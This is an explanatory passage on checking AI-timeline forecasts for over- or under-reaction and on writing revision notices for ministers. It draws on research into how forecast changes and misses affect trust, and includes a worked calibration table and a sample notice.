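The test measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. This is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a well-calibrated forecaster who uses evidence properly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

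Suppose a forecast stands at 50%, and tomorrow's evidence is equally likely to move it to 30% or 70%. Either way, the squared change is 0.2², or 0.04, and uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of doing X by the end of 2030, then revises the forecast to 30%, back to 50%, and up to 70%.

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in *p*(1 − *p*) |
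|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The forecast has moved three times as much as the test predicts, but that doesn't by itself show overreaction, because the two totals have to match only on average over many forecasts. If each piece of evidence was equally likely to move the forecast up or down by 20 points, a perfect forecaster would follow this exact path one time in eight. The second revision could just as easily have gone from 30% to 10%, which would have greatly reduced the uncertainty.

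The result also depends on whether AI does X in time. If it does, the last step from 70% to 100% brings the total movement to 0.21, which is less than the total fall in uncertainty of 0.25, so the record looks slightly sluggish. If it doesn't, the last step from 70% to 0% brings the total movement to 0.61, and a record with the same three revisions looks very jumpy.

The test becomes useful once an office has kept dozens of forecasts on different subjects. Forecasts that move much more than their uncertainty falls suggest that the forecasters overreact to news, while much less movement suggests that they react too slowly. Forecasts that all depend on the speed of AI progress provide less evidence, because one surprise moves them all.

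The AI Futures Project's record is too short for this test, and most of it consists of median dates for milestones that changed between forecasts. Even where its ranges can be converted to probabilities, the result is uninformative. Kokotajlo's implied probability of an automated coder by the end of 2029 rose from about 50% at the turn of 2026 to a little under 90% in August. Treated as one step, this rise passes the test exactly, but any single step from 50% would do the same.

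Another check is whether the direction of the revisions was predictable. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. The group moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. This is only weak evidence for Mowshowitz's complaint that people were slow to react, because if each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

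### What revisions and misses do to trust

Forecasters sometimes hold back a revision because they fear looking inconsistent. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested this fear in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020). Participants decided whether to close schools, using snowfall forecasts that either stayed the same or changed as the day approached. Changing the forecast reduced trust, but getting the snowfall wrong reduced it more. A forecaster who keeps an outdated number to look consistent therefore risks losing more trust than they would by revising it. With AI, that loss may take years to arrive, which makes it more tempting to delay the revision.

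Readers can also take a revision as the start of a trend. In *Forecasting forecasts* (2015), Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen showed people two successive forecasts from experts and asked what they expected next. People expected the probability to keep moving in the same direction. An official who saw the AI Futures Project move its dates earlier three times, in April, August and November 2026, may expect another shift and plan for an even earlier date than anyone has forecast.

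The forecaster should say that they have already taken the trend into account in the new figure. The average change at the next revision should be zero, but a rise and a fall need not be equally likely, so it would be slightly wrong to say that they are. For example, a forecast of 90% might have a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 95% and a one-in-ten chance of falling to 45%, which still averages to 90%.

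Publishing a range beforehand reduces the damage when a forecast misses. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues ran an experiment on inflation forecasts with 1,600 people in the UK. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy and forecast the next three. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart covering 70% or 90% of likely outcomes. Next they learned that the bank had missed the first year by a small or large amount, and finally they saw its updated forecast. They could revise their own forecasts at each stage and earned money for accuracy.

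At first, people who saw the single line stayed slightly closer to the bank's forecast than those who saw a fan chart. After the miss, participants moved sharply away from the forecast, especially when the miss was large and took inflation further from where the bank expected it to settle. Those who had seen a fan chart moved away less. The bank's updated forecast brought people only part of the way back. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, because the forecaster gives up a little influence at the start and loses less when the forecast misses.

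The experiment measured how closely people followed the bank, which is only a rough measure of trust. The bank's forecasts were also the best possible ones for the invented economy, so participants were right to return to them, but nobody can promise that AI forecasts will be that good. Still, a separate test by the same team suggests why giving a bare number is risky. The team showed members of the public a single line and asked how much uncertainty it showed. Half correctly answered that they couldn't tell, but most of the rest thought there was little. A minister who has heard only "2028" may also assume that the forecaster was sure of it, and feel misled when the forecast changes.

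### Writing the revision notice

A revision notice needs the old figure, the new figure, the reason for the change, what did not change, and the next review date. Here is how an adviser could have written one for a minister in November 2026.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Old figure | In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. |
| New figure | On 10 November, he and his colleagues called it likely in 2027. We have asked them for a percentage. |
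| Cause | Mainly METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. |
| What did not change | The milestone, and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. |
| Next review | 1 February 2027, or sooner if METR corrects its estimate. |

The notice should include the old figure, even if it is embarrassing. Without it, readers will compare the new figure with whatever they remember, which may be a date for a different milestone or from another forecaster. In explaining the change, the forecaster should distinguish new evidence from changes of judgement and corrected mistakes. If the cause was an arithmetical error, the forecaster should call it an error, because "new analysis" would suggest that the world had changed.

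"What did not change" is the part people most often leave out, and it can matter most to a minister. The earlier briefing on X promised a lower forecast if AI failed that spring's tests. If it fails, the notice could read:

> On 1 January 2027 we gave a 50% chance that AI does X by the end of 2030, if nobody deliberately slows development. We now give 35%. AI failed this spring's tests on month-long projects, and we said in January that we would lower the forecast if that happened. The definition of X, the deadline and the condition have not changed. We will review the forecast on 1 December 2027, or within two weeks if an AI passes the tests. We still recommend licensing the largest AI models, but would drop that recommendation if the chance fell to 5%.

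The second paragraph keeps the minister from reopening a decision that the revision doesn't affect. A revision that does change the decision needs just as much prominence. If a forecast moves from 78% to 82% and the minister's threshold is 80%, the notice should open by saying that the decision has changed, although the forecast has hardly moved.

With a fixed review date, a revision needn't look like an emergency or an admission of failure. The date also gives the forecaster an occasion to report that nothing has changed, so officials don't have to guess whether an old number still stands. Small changes can wait for that date, but a change that crosses a known threshold should be reported at once. The notice should go to everyone who received the old figure, including any staff member who put it in a minister's speech.
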